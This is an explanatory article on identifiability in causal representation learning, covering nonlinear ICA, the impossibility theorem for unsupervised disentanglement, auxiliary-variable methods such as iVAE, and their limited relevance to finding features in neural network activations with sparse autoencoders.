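# Identifiability theorems in causal representation learning and their limited use in interpretability

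## What does it mean to identify a hidden variable or a feature?

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the hidden causes behind raw data, such as the objects and lights behind an image, and the causal relations among them. Much of the work consists of theorems about when data determine the hidden causes and when no amount of data can. Interpretability researchers look for meaningful units inside trained neural networks, in the numbers a network computes between input and output. Researchers in both fields need a standard, which statisticians call identifiability, for when they have found a hidden quantity rather than another that fits the evidence equally well.

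### Latent variables and the mixing function

Suppose a camera photographs a ball on a table under a lamp. Three numbers determine each photograph: the ball's position across the table (z₁), its position along the table (z₂) and the lamp's brightness (z₃). These are latent variables, unobserved quantities that help generate the photograph. Together they form the vector z. The photograph x is a list of perhaps a million pixel values, and the mixing function g turns the three numbers into those pixels, so x = g(z). Someone who has only the photographs, and knows neither g nor z, tries to learn a function h that turns a photograph into three numbers, ẑ = h(x), which ideally correspond to the ball's position and the lamp's brightness.

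A model can reproduce every photograph perfectly and still return the wrong three numbers. Let m be any invertible map that scrambles the latent variables z. Since g(z) = g(m⁻¹(m(z))), a model with latent variables m(z) and mixing function g∘m⁻¹ generates the same photographs. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) bases its definition of identifiability on this fact. Suppose a researcher assumes that g belongs to some family of functions and that the distribution of z belongs to some family of distributions. These assumptions rule out any m for which the scrambled model violates either of them. The latent variables are then identifiable up to the scramblings that remain.

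That set defines an equivalence class, the solutions that we cannot distinguish using the available evidence. Adding assumptions or new kinds of data may shrink this class. Full uniqueness is seldom the goal, since it doesn't matter whether brightness is the first coordinate or the third.

### Equivalence classes from weak to strong

Theorems differ in the class they reach, and the class decides what a user may say about a single learned coordinate.

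| True and learned variables agree up to | Example with the ball and lamp | What one learned coordinate tells a user |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | ẑ₁ = z₁ + z₂z₃ | Nothing reliable by itself; only the three coordinates together retain all the information |
| An invertible affine map | ẑ₁ = 2z₁ − z₂ + 5z₃ + 1 | It is a weighted sum of the true variables plus a constant, with unknown weights |
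| An invertible map within each block | ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are the ball's distance and angle from a corner of the table; ẑ₃ depends on brightness alone | It depends on the variables in one block and on no others |
| Permutation and rescaling | ẑ₁ = 3z₃ | It is one true variable, in unknown units and in an unknown place on the list |

An affine map keeps flat boundaries flat, so if one separates bright scenes from dark ones in the true variables, another does so in the learned variables, and a user can find it with a few labelled photographs. But no single learned coordinate has to track brightness. When variables are identified only in blocks, a user can change the ball's position without changing the lamp, but cannot change one position coordinate without changing the other.

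Neither the affine class nor the blockwise class contains the other, because an affine map may mix position with brightness and a blockwise map may bend the position coordinates nonlinearly. Permutation and rescaling is the only class contained in all the others. Many theorems prove a slightly weaker result, in which each learned coordinate is an invertible function of one true variable, for example ẑ₁ = z₃³. Moran and Aragam use this version to define disentanglement, the property that each learned coordinate follows one factor of variation. A user can then rank scenes by the learned brightness coordinate, but a value twice as large no longer means twice as much light.

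The strength of the class needed depends on the task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an affine class suffices for sorting inputs into two categories. Steering, which means deliberately changing a model's activations to change its behaviour, would need blocks, and editing one item of a model's knowledge would need individual coordinates. They list the weakest class that works in practice as an open research question.

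Even the strongest class of identifiability does not tell us what a variable means. Moran and Aragam point out that principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance in data, returns well-defined factors that are often hard to interpret. To learn that ẑ₁ is brightness, somebody still has to compare it with labels, or vary it and look at the resulting pictures.

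### From disentangled factors to causal variables

Researchers wanted to separate hidden factors before most of these ideas were made precise. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, argued that a learning algorithm's success depends largely on how well its representation separates the explanatory factors behind the data. In their example, which resembles the ball and lamp, light sources, object shapes and surface materials interact in an image, and shadows create apparent edges where no object ends. A network could be trained to ignore lighting, but a later task might depend on it, so they recommended disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as practical. They left open how to turn that advice into a training objective. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) presented a model that was one attempt.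 Its motivating case was face photographs, where a person's identity can dominate the pixels even when the task is to read the expression.

Early work on disentanglement mostly looked for statistically independent factors. This made it similar to nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA), which studies how to recover independent latent variables from nonlinear mixtures of them. Independence turned out to be too weak an assumption to determine the factors uniquely, for reasons given in the next section. Real-world factors are also often dependent. For example, forks and knives tend to appear together, but a useful representation of a dinner table should list them separately.

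That example comes from *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), which set out the research program under its present name. Research on causality had mostly started with variables that somebody had already chosen, such as altitude and temperature, and studied which influenced which. Schölkopf and colleagues asked how to discover the causal variables from low-level observations, assuming that an unknown nonlinear function of those variables produces the data.

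Their formal tool was the structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Suppose the lamp has a sensor that brightens it as the ball moves across the table:

z₁ := u₁, z₂ := u₂, z₃ := 2z₁ + u₃

The u terms are independent noise, and u₃ might be flicker in the power supply. The variables are independent in the special case where none of them causes another. Here brightness (z₃) depends on position (z₁), so a method that requires independent coordinates cannot return both. At best it returns z₁ and the flicker u₃.

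The flicker works as well as the brightness for reproducing photographs, since either one, taken with z₁, determines the other, but the two differ under intervention. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, as when someone disconnects the sensor and sets the brightness to 5. Imitating this with the flicker would require setting u₃ = 5 − 2z₁ for each photograph, which ties the noise to the ball's position. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes or its noise, as when someone installs a steadier power supply. That change is easy to express through u₃ alone. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) make the general point in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* that rewriting a causal model in terms of its noise preserves the distribution of the data but loses the natural description of interventions on the variables themselves.

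That description is useful because causal mechanisms tend to stay the same when circumstances change. Schölkopf and colleagues compare weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The spread of altitudes differs between the countries, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs too, but the way altitude affects temperature stays about the same. They conjecture that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms, and that a learner can use this to find the right variables.

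According to Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, a full solution consists of the latent variables, the causal graph connecting them, and the mechanisms. Recovering the variables does not determine the graph. Suppose a method has recovered the ball's position and the lamp's brightness exactly. Their joint distribution can be factored as either p(z₁)p(z₃ | z₁) or p(z₃)p(z₁ | z₃), so without further assumptions we cannot tell from the photographs whether the ball affects the lamp or the lamp affects the ball. Moran and Aragam therefore distinguish statistical identifiability, which concerns the latent variables and the mixing function, from causal identifiability, which concerns the graph, and neither implies the other.

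### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers from the vector before it. The vector at a given layer for a given input is the activation, written a. Joshi and colleagues adopt a geometric usage in which a feature is a direction or subspace in the space of these vectors, proposed as a unit of the network's representation. Some researchers also require a feature to be meaningful to people, but in the geometric usage a feature's meaning to people needs separate evidence.

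The obvious candidates for units are neurons, the individual numbers in the vector. Many neurons take part in several unrelated computations. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, a plane can hold three feature directions at 120 degrees to one another. If one feature is active with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, and a cut-off at zero removes the negative readings. If two features are active with strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at a time.

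A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this overlap. It is a small second network that researchers train on stored activations. Its encoder φ turns an activation into a code, a long list of coefficients of which most are zero. Its decoder ψ rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, each direction being one atom. Training minimises

E‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

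The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term sums the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets how strongly it pushes them towards zero.

Reconstruction alone cannot determine the coordinate system. In *Understanding Language Models 1*, a blog post that compares the two fields, Song (2026) writes the activations as a product WA of directions and coefficients and notes that (WR)(R⁻¹A) gives the same activations for any rotation R. The sparsity penalty, however, can change under rotation. A point with code (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, but in axes turned by 45 degrees its coefficients have sizes 0.71 and 0.71, and the penalty is 1.41. Song therefore calls sparsity the identifiability constraint. Joshi and colleagues more cautiously note that several sparse dictionaries may reach similar values of the objective, so a low value does not show that the dictionary is unique.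 Showing that only one dictionary can minimize the objective requires a theorem with conditions on the data.

Activation patching is an intervention on the network itself. A researcher replaces some of the activations in one run with those from another, lets the computation continue, and measures the change in output. For example, the researcher might copy activations from a prompt that a language model refuses into a run on a prompt that it answers, and check whether it now refuses. According to Joshi and colleagues, such an experiment supports the claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this place contains the only mechanism of refusal.

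### The two problems side by side

| | Causal representation learning | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Observations x, such as images or gene measurements, sometimes under several experimental conditions | Activations for any chosen input, the weights, and every step of the computation |
| Unknown | The latent variables, the mixing function, the causal graph, often the number of variables | Which directions or subspaces are features, how many there are, what they stand for |
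| Open to manipulation | Conditions in the world, often without knowledge of which latent variable responds | Any input and any activation; a feature only once somebody has proposed a direction for it |

Interpretability researchers have far better access to the systems they study than, for example, biologists do. A biologist who disables a gene may not know which hidden process this affects, whereas an interpretability researcher can overwrite any value in a network and rerun the same input. But interpretability researchers haven't agreed on what they are trying to identify, while theorems in causal representation learning generally assume that true latent variables exist and generated the data.

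To apply an identifiability theorem to a network, we have to specify what z refers to. It could be the causes of the input. If x = g(z) and the layers up to some point compute a = F(x), then a = F(g(z)), so the activations are another mixture of the same latent variables. A theorem about mixtures then applies if the combined function meets its conditions, but it may well not meet them if a layer discards the lamp's brightness. Alternatively, z could be the quantities that the network itself computes with, such as an intermediate sum in an addition. No process outside the network generates those quantities, and nobody has a list of their true values.

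Joshi and colleagues respond to the missing list by asking instead what a representation allows a person to discover through particular interactions. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. A person can't tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but can with a magnet. On this view, a feature is identified relative to a set of experiments. This makes the claim of identification testable, but the claim no longer implies that the feature is the true one.

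### Recovery of the truth and agreement between runs

"Finding the right variables" can refer to either of two tests. Ground-truth recovery compares the learned variables with those that generated the data, so it can only be used when the generating variables are known, as in a simulation. Run-to-run stability compares the results of training twice, for example from different random starting points, and can be tested without knowing the true variables.

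If two runs of a method both recover the true variables up to permutation and rescaling, their results differ from each other only by a permutation and a rescaling, so the method is stable. But a method can be stable without recovering the true variables. For example, in photographs where brightness rises with the ball's position, principal component analysis may return the same blend of brightness and position every time. Readable features don't establish recovery either. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automated scores for how well a verbal description fits a feature can be high even on random structure.

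Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement, but it can have more than one cause. If two dictionaries differ by more than the permitted changes, at least one of them is wrong. The objective may have several equally good solutions, or training may have stopped before reaching the best one. An identifiability theorem covers only the first cause, because it describes models that fit the data distribution exactly. Nobody knows the true variables in a real language model, so stability is usually the only one of the two tests that a researcher can run.

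## Why can hidden variables not be recovered from observations alone?

Suppose the ball's position across the table and the lamp's brightness vary independently. A model that returns two dependent coordinates must then be wrong. But independence isn't enough to show that a model has recovered position and brightness, because many pairs of independent coordinates fit the same photographs, and most of them blend the two. This ambiguity arises only for Gaussian variables if the mixing function is linear, but for every distribution if the mixing function can be any nonlinear function.

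### Rotating Gaussian variables

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussians, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation does not change that distance, so the rotated pair has the same density. Turning by 45 degrees gives ẑ₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. These are again independent standard Gaussians, although each contains equal amounts of both original variables.

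If the observations are x = Az for some invertible matrix A, then for any rotation R, the matrix AR⁻¹ and the rotated variables Rz produce exactly the same data, however much we collect. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, also give a counting argument for Gaussian variables. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero is fully determined by its covariances, and n observed variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, which is too few to determine the n² unknown entries of A.

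Other distributions do change under rotation. If z₁ and z₂ are uniform between −1 and 1, their values fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. The new coordinates are uncorrelated but no longer independent, because when ẑ₁ takes its largest value, √2, ẑ₂ must be 0. A test for independence can therefore detect the rotation.

Linear independent component analysis (linear ICA) relies on this. After rescaling and decorrelating the observations, the only unknown left is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Suppose that rotating z₁ and z₂ by an angle θ gives two variables that are also independent. The logarithm of their joint density is then a function of one plus a function of the other, so its mixed second derivative is zero. For two variables with smooth densities p₁ and p₂, this works out to

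sin θ cos θ · [(log p₁)″(z₁) − (log p₂)″(z₂)] = 0 for all z₁ and z₂.

The equation holds if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the variables or flips their signs. For any other θ, the two second derivatives must agree at every pair of values, so both must equal the same constant. Only a Gaussian has a log density with a constant second derivative, so both variables must be Gaussian. If just one is Gaussian, its constant second derivative cannot match the other's, which varies, so θ must still be a multiple of 90 degrees. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) state the general theorem in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, which is that linear ICA recovers independent variables up to permutation and rescaling if at most one of them is Gaussian.

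### Independent coordinates from nonlinear mixtures

Nothing comparable holds for unrestricted nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are then always infinitely many solutions. One of their constructions goes back to work by Darmois in 1952 and uses conditional distribution functions. Take two observed variables x₁ and x₂. Keep the first, y₁ = x₁, and replace the second by

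y₂ = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

The variable y₂ is the rank of x₂ among the values that occur with the given x₁. If y₂ = 0.7, then x₂ is larger than 70% of them. For continuous variables, this rank is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every value of x₁, so y₂ is independent of y₁. Together, y₁ and y₂ determine x₁ and x₂, so no information is lost.

For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose we observe x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂. If z = (0.2, 0.6), then x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.6. Among all cases with x₁ = 0.8, x₂ is uniform between 0 and 0.8, so its rank among them is y₂ = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. We can also replace x₁ with its rank among all cases, which is 0.8²/2 = 0.32. This gives the pair (0.32, 0.75). Computed this way for every case, the two ranks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, just as z₁ and z₂ are. But if z₁ rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while z₂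 stays at 0.6, the pair becomes about (0.41, 0.67), so changing one true variable changes both ranks.

This mixture is linear, so linear ICA would recover z₁ and z₂ from it. The false solution appears only because we allowed nonlinear unmixing. There are infinitely many such solutions because we could have started with some other smooth function of x₁ and x₂ instead of x₁. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence is the only criterion. In the photographs, the value of a single pixel could count as one.

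Assuming that the true variables are non-Gaussian no longer helps, since we can reshape each coordinate to have any distribution we like. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the construction assumes independent, identically distributed samples. Successive frames of a film contain extra information because they depend on each other, and assuming such dependence is one way to make the variables recoverable again.

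### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

Machine learning researchers nevertheless went on to train deep networks to disentangle factors without labels, mostly by pushing the learned coordinates towards independence. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this cannot work for arbitrary data. Let z have two or more independent coordinates and a density. There are then infinitely many invertible maps f, from the possible values of z to the same set of values, with two properties:

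- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Almost everywhere, a change in any one coordinate of z changes every coordinate of f(z).

Their proof builds these maps from the Gaussian rotation:

1. Replace each factor by its rank, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and then by the standard Gaussian value that has the same rank.
2. Apply a rotation or another orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, so that every new coordinate draws on every old one. The variables remain independent standard Gaussians.
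3. Undo the first step, coordinate by coordinate, which restores the original distributions.

With two uniform factors between 0 and 1 and a 45-degree rotation, the steps give these values:

| True factors | As Gaussians | After rotation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
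| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

Raising the first factor from 0.5 to 0.9 moves both new coordinates from 0.5 to about 0.82, yet the new coordinates are still independent and uniform. Rotating the square directly would have produced a diamond, which would reveal the rotation. Converting the factors to Gaussians before rotating, and converting back afterward, produces a square again.

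If the latent variables z generate photographs through the true mixing function g, then for any invertible scrambling f, the variables f(z) generate the same photographs through the mixing function g∘f⁻¹. A representation with one coordinate for each factor in z must be entangled with respect to f(z), and vice versa. Since the photographs are identical, no method that uses only photographs can be right in both cases.

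Locatello and colleagues say the result is perhaps unsurprising, given what was already known about nonlinear ICA. They added to this by showing explicitly that the false variables can be completely entangled with the true ones. The theorem covers only independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

The theorem rules out any guarantee that an algorithm will recover the true factors from observations alone on all data sets. Someone with labels could still extract them from the entangled coordinates, since f is invertible. Even without labels, an algorithm may succeed on a particular data set if it happens to favour the true solution over the false ones. That preference has to come from the method and suit the data. Locatello and colleagues call these preferences inductive biases and ask researchers to state them openly.

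### Twelve thousand trained models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out how well existing methods worked in practice. They compared six variants of the variational autoencoder, in which one network encodes an image as a distribution over latent values and another rebuilds the image from those values. Training also pulls the latent values towards independent standard Gaussians. Each variant adds its own form of regularization to encourage disentanglement. The researchers used six regularization strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets of fairly simple images, such as shapes, cars and small toys, whose true factors were known. All the models had the same network architecture, with ten latent dimensions.

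They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement, all of which require labels or access to the true generating process. No method was consistently the best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores, and method and regularization strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed, so a model with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting.

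Variation between seeds would matter less if researchers could pick out the good runs. Locatello and colleagues tried to do this without labels, using reconstruction error and several other quantities, but none had a clear relationship with disentanglement. They also tried choosing settings on a labelled data set and transferring them to another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 80.7% of trials when the data set and the measure stayed the same. That fell to 59.3% on a different data set and to 54.9% when the measure changed as well, which is only slightly better than chance. The 80.7% result is of little use to someone without labels, because it requires labels for the data they want to disentangle.

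Most methods decorrelated the latent values sampled during training, but users normally take the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation, and the coordinates of these means often remained correlated. Models with higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably need fewer labelled examples to learn a later task. The researchers are cautious about this last finding because few of the models had disentangled the factors well.

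These failures are compatible with the theorem but do not follow from it. The experiment does not show how much of the difference between seeds comes from a lack of identifiability and how much from imperfect training. Locatello and colleagues also fixed the range of settings in advance and concede that particular methods might have scored higher with other settings. The failure of model selection is the most important result, because even if good models were common, a researcher without labels would not have known which were good.

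### Restricting the mixing function

The false solutions need a very flexible mixing function. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for whatever structure real generative processes may have. If we know that the true g belongs to a narrow class of functions, we can discard every false solution whose mixing function g∘f⁻¹ falls outside that class.

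Most proposals restrict the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of g. Its i-th column describes how the pixels respond to a small change in zᵢ. The strictest of the common conditions is local isometry, JᵀJ = I, which means that a small step in the latent variables always produces a change of the same length in the observations. The map f from the worked example fails this condition because, near (0.9, 0.5), it stretches small changes in the first factor to about 1.5 times their size and shrinks small changes in the second to about 0.66 times their size. If g is a local isometry, then g∘f⁻¹ is not, so we can reject it.

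If two local isometries g and g̃ generate the same data, then g̃⁻¹∘g is a local isometry from one set of latent values to another of the same dimension. A classical theorem of Liouville implies that such a map is affine, so the two sets can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. Linear ICA then removes the rotation, provided the variables are non-Gaussian.

Horan, Richardson and Weiss turned this argument into a method in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (2021). An algorithm called Hessian eigenmaps first fits a flat coordinate system to small neighbourhoods of images and joins the pieces, which recovers the factors up to a linear map. Linear ICA then finds the least Gaussian directions. They proved that, given infinite data, the combination recovers the true factors up to permutation and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each factor.

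Horan and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of realistic pictures from an image generator, and it succeeded on all of them. Each set had two known factors, such as a cat's pose and the colour of its fur. On one set of cat pictures, the average correlation between true and recovered factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for an autoencoder. The method has one setting, the size of the neighbourhoods, which they chose by checking how nearly isometric the result was. This check requires no labels, so unsupervised model selection worked in this case. However, the test conditions favoured the method. There were only two factors per set, the researchers sampled both uniformly, and they did not tune the competing autoencoders exhaustively.

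Whether local isometry is a reasonable assumption depends on the scene. For example, Horan and colleagues cite proofs that it holds for a white square moving over a black background. They also note that any smooth surface of images has an isometric coordinate system, at least approximately, but its coordinates may not match the true factors.

In the ball and lamp example, a method that looks for isometric coordinates can return the wrong variables. Suppose that only the lamp's brightness and the ball's position across the table vary, that every pixel value is proportional to the brightness, and that moving the ball only shifts a pattern. A given movement of the ball then changes the pixels twice as much when the lamp is twice as bright. Brightness and position behave like the radius and angle of a point in a plane, and the isometric coordinates are the point's horizontal and vertical coordinates.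 Each of these depends on both brightness and position, so the method would return them instead of brightness and position.

Weaker conditions admit more scenes but prove less. For independent latent variables, with suitable conditions on their distributions, the main results are:

| Mixing functions | Condition on J | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Local isometries | JᵀJ = I | Order and direction of the variables |
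| Conformal maps, which preserve angles | JᵀJ = λ²I, where λ can vary from place to place | Order, direction, a shift and one common scale |
| Orthogonal maps | JᵀJ is diagonal | No continuous family of false solutions around the true one; Buchholz and colleagues left open whether distant ones exist |
| Volume-preserving maps | The determinant of J is 1 or −1 (for equal dimensions) | False solutions exist, including ones arbitrarily close to the true one |

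Buchholz and colleagues proved the results for conformal maps in three or more dimensions, orthogonal maps and volume-preserving maps, and extended earlier work on conformal maps in two dimensions. The worked example shows why restricting g to volume-preserving maps fails. The map f keeps a uniform distribution uniform, so it cannot change areas. If g preserves volume, g∘f⁻¹ does too, so the restriction does not rule it out.

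The ball and lamp do satisfy the orthogonality condition, because in that idealised scene the pixel changes caused by position are at right angles to those caused by brightness. The most ambitious claims therefore concern orthogonal maps. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) presents a proof that orthogonality can identify the factors even when they are statistically dependent. The proof also assumes, among other things, that all combinations of factor values can occur and that factors do not interact in ways that appear only when several vary together.

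Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field. We can describe its position by two Cartesian coordinates or by distance and angle. The grid lines meet at right angles in both systems, so we cannot use orthogonality to choose between them. Simon and colleagues prefer Cartesian coordinates because all their combinations occur on the field. But which variables count as the factors under this rule depends on the shape of the field. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, all combinations of distance and angle occur, while some combinations of Cartesian coordinates do not, so we would have to choose distance and angle.

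Simon and colleagues replace assumptions about the latent distribution with assumptions about how factors act on observations. Their result is therefore better read as an answer to the request for explicit inductive biases than as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, which is how they describe it. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) takes a similar approach and treats orthogonality as one of several conditions on the generator that can identify factors under a broad range of latent distributions.

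### Assumptions that hold only approximately

No real camera is an exact local isometry, so a theorem that requires one may be of little practical use. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) showed that only some identifiability results still hold when their assumptions are slightly violated.

Identifiability is fragile for piecewise linear mixing functions. If the latent variables are Gaussian, these functions are provably identifiable up to a linear map. But they can also approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, including the false solutions. One false solution rotates each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, which twists the variables into a spiral but leaves their Gaussian distribution unchanged. Buchholz and Schölkopf generated data with a piecewise linear approximation of this twist and started a variational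 autoencoder at the true solution. Training moved it to a plain rotation of the data. The mixing function was identifiable in theory, but the evidence for it in the data was too weak to outweigh the autoencoder's bias towards simple functions.

They raise a similar worry about analytic functions, which a power series can describe. The values of an analytic function on a small region determine it everywhere, whereas a function that is only smooth can behave quite differently outside that region, and data can hardly show which kind we have. Simon and colleagues' theorem assumes analytic mixing functions, so the worry applies to it unless someone shows that the theorem tolerates small violations of this assumption.

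For local isometries, Buchholz and Schölkopf obtained a positive result. Let Θ measure how far the Jacobian of the mixing function is from a rotation, aggregated over all latent values. Among the models that fit the data, choose one that is as close as possible to a local isometry. If the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, the average correlation between true and recovered variables, after matching them up in the best order, is at least

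1 − CΘ²

Halving the deviation from isometry therefore cuts the maximum loss the bound allows to a quarter. When Θ is large, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing, which is unavoidable because the latent variables are not identifiable under unrestricted mixing. The constant C depends on the latent distribution, among other things, so a researcher who doesn't know that distribution cannot calculate how much recovery the bound guarantees for a real data set.

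## How do labels, paired examples and sparsity make recovery possible?

The false solutions in the previous section scramble the latent variables without changing their distribution. A scrambling that preserves one distribution usually changes another, so observations collected under several known conditions can rule it out. Pairs of related observations can also rule out false solutions, as can the assumption that each variable affects only a few other variables or only a few pixels.

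### Time segments as labels

Suppose only the ball's position z₁ and the lamp's brightness z₃ vary, both measured from their averages, and that they are independent Gaussians. In the first hour, both have variance 1, so a rotation by 45 degrees gives two new independent coordinates. In the second hour, the brightness has variance 4, and the same rotation gives coordinates with a covariance of −1.5. Requiring independence in every hour therefore rules out this rotation. The hour is an auxiliary variable, an observed quantity u that changes the distribution of the latent variables.

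Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this into a method:

1. Cut a time series into segments and label each data point with its segment number.
2. Train a network to guess the segment from the data point. The last hidden layer computes features h(x), and a logistic regression bases its guess on weighted sums of them.
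3. Discard the classifier and apply linear ICA to the features.

They assume that the log density of each latent variable in segment τ is λᵢ(τ)q(zᵢ) minus a normalising constant. If q(z) = −z²/2, the variable is Gaussian and λᵢ(τ) is the inverse of its variance. The density of a photograph x also depends on how much the mixing function stretches or compresses space at that point. But the mixing function is the same in every segment, so this unknown factor cancels when we compare two segments:

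log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(zᵢ) + constant

With unlimited data and segments of equal length, the weighted sums in an optimal classifier equal the left-hand side. These sums therefore contain information about the hidden variables that does not depend on the shape of the mixing function.

For example, suppose the inverse variances of position and brightness are (1, 1) in the first segment, (2, 1) in the second and (1, 2) in the third. Subtracting the first segment's log density from the second's gives −z₁²/2 plus a constant, so the relative density of a photograph in the two segments depends only on the ball's position. Comparing the third segment with the first gives −z₃²/2 plus a constant. Usually several variables change at once, and each comparison gives only a weighted sum of their terms. To solve for n separate terms, we need n linearly independent comparisons, and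 therefore at least n + 1 segments.

The features then equal the functions q(zᵢ) up to an invertible affine map. Linear ICA can remove the mixing because q(zᵢ) cannot be Gaussian. It must have an upper bound for the density to integrate to 1, and a Gaussian variable has none. The method returns something like zᵢ² or |zᵢ| rather than zᵢ, so the sign is lost. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the signs are also identifiable for Gaussians with changing variance, but warn that the procedure in their proof may be very difficult to implement.

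In simulations with 20 hidden variables, the method recovered q(zᵢ) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while the comparison methods failed. Its accuracy rose with the number of segments and fell with the number of layers in the mixing network. Nobody knows the true sources in recordings of brain activity, so a test on those recordings could show only that the method's features were better than those of other methods for classifying what a volunteer was seeing, hearing or feeling.

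### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, generalised this result and built it into a variational autoencoder, which they call iVAE. An ordinary variational autoencoder uses one fixed distribution for the latent variables. In iVAE the distribution depends on u:

p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] exp( Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u) ), with j running from 1 to k

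This is a conditionally factorial exponential-family prior. The latent variables are independent given u because the density is a product over i, although they may be dependent overall. Each factor belongs to an exponential family. The functions Tᵢⱼ are the same under all conditions, and the numbers λᵢⱼ(u) are their weights under condition u. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance change with u, k = 2 and the two functions are z and z². Qᵢ does not depend on u, and Zᵢ(u) makes the density integrate to 1.

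The theorem assumes that different latent values never produce the same noise-free observation. It also requires nk + 1 values of u at which the weights differ in linearly independent ways. If two such models fit the data exactly, their functions T agree up to an invertible affine map. The proof again subtracts a baseline condition u₀, which removes everything that depends on the mixing function alone. This leaves nk unknown numbers Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) for each observation, and each further value of u gives one linear equation in them.

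For the ball and lamp, n = 3, so if both means and variances change, we need seven values of u. A label with only two values, such as day and night, gives one equation for six unknowns. Extra values do not help if they all change the variables in the same way. For example, if the three variables have equal variances that always rise and fall together, a rotation preserves their distribution in every hour, no matter how many we record.

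If k is at least 2 and some smoothness conditions hold, the affine map reduces to a reordering, and each learned variable is an invertible function of one true variable. The same holds for k = 1 if T is not monotonic, as with z². Gaussian variables whose means change while their variances stay fixed are an important exception. They are identifiable only up to an affine map, because we can rotate the variables and their means together without changing the data.

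Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on five simulated variables with 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. The average correlation between true and recovered variables was above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the variables. Khemakhem and colleagues also constructed a case in which time-contrastive learning fails. A single observed variable was enough to tell the segments apart, so the classifier scored well without unmixing the variables. iVAE avoided this failure because it has to model the whole distribution of observations. Its guarantee assumes infinite data, a sufficiently flexible encoder and an optimiser that finds the best solution. In the published paper, they also claimed identifiability for discrete observations, but they withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

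Conditional independence is the most restrictive assumption for causal representation learning. If a sensor brightens the lamp as the ball moves across the table, brightness depends on position within every hour, and recording more hours does not remove that dependence.

### Pairs in which few things change

Two photographs of the same table, taken a moment apart, often differ in only one or two ways. Locatello, Poole and colleagues studied what can be learned from such pairs in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020). In their model, the first photograph is generated from latent variables z. For the second, a fixed number of randomly chosen coordinates of z take new values and the rest stay the same. The learner knows how many coordinates change but not which ones.

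The false coordinates from the previous section fail this test because changing one true factor moved both of them. If exactly one factor changes in every pair, a model using those coordinates would need two changes to explain the difference.
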